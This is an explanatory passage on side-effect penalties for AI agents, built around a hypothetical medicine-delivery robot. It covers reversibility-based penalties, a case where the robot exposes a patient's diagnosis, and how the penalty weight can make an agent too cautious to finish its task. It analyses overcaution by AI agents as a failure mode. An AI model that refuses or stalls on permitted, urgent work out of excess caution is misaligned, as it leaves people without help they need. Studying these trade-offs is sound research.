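Suppose the delivery robot is carrying medicine, and its screen shows the patient's name and diagnosis to a stranger by the lift. The robot can clear the screen, return to where it was, and still reach every part of the platform and deliver every parcel. If its description of the world covers only its position, its parcels and its screen, the disclosure counts as fully reversible, and the penalty for lost options is zero. But the patient has lost her privacy, and the robot cannot restore it.

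A full description of the state would include what the stranger knows. The disclosure would then be irreversible by Grinsztajn and colleagues' definition, unless the stranger forgot what they had learned. The designers could add this information to the state description, or give the agent an extra reward function for keeping secrets. They would also have to give the stranger's knowledge enough weight, because one piece of knowledge might affect only a small share of the states the robot can reach. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback which states matter more. All of these solutions require someone to recognize that disclosure is harmful, so they no longer protect against harms nobody has thought of.

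Judging actions by their reversibility also misses temporary harms. If the robot runs over a person's foot, she may recover completely, but she was still hurt. And some irreversible actions do good, as Grinsztajn and colleagues note, because they remove a risk permanently. Filling in the shaft under the metal plate would be an example.

### Too much caution

An agent that holds back too often can cause harm by failing to prevent it. Suppose the delivery robot is carrying urgent medicine and comes to an unfamiliar stretch of floor. If it crosses, it has a 1% chance of falling, and a fall counts as 10,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 100 units. If it waits, there is a 20% chance that the delay harms the patient, which counts as 1,000 units, so the expected harm is 200 units. The robot should cross unless its chance of falling is above 2%, but it has no experience of this floor from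 which to estimate that chance.

The penalties can stop an agent from acting at all. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, so the agent could earn nothing more from the extra reward functions. The scaled penalty for this loss was exactly 1, which was then multiplied by the designer's weight λ. When λ was above 1, the penalty exceeded the reward and the agent never finished its task. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This is safer than starting low, but side effects return if the designer lowers λ too far.

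Overman and Bayati's method adjusts the weight while the agent is working. The weight rises after a loss and falls after a safe action, so that the long-run rate of losses stays within a chosen target. With a target of 1%, 99 safe actions cancel the extra caution from one full loss. The agent therefore keeps getting bolder until a loss occurs, which is acceptable only if the losses are small.

A designer can also use abstaining to gain time. Liaw and Plaut warn that abstaining can make an agent too cautious, but they point out that the agent may need to stay safe on its own only until help arrives. While the delivery robot waits, an engineer can come and test the floor. This works if she gets there before the patient needs the medicine.
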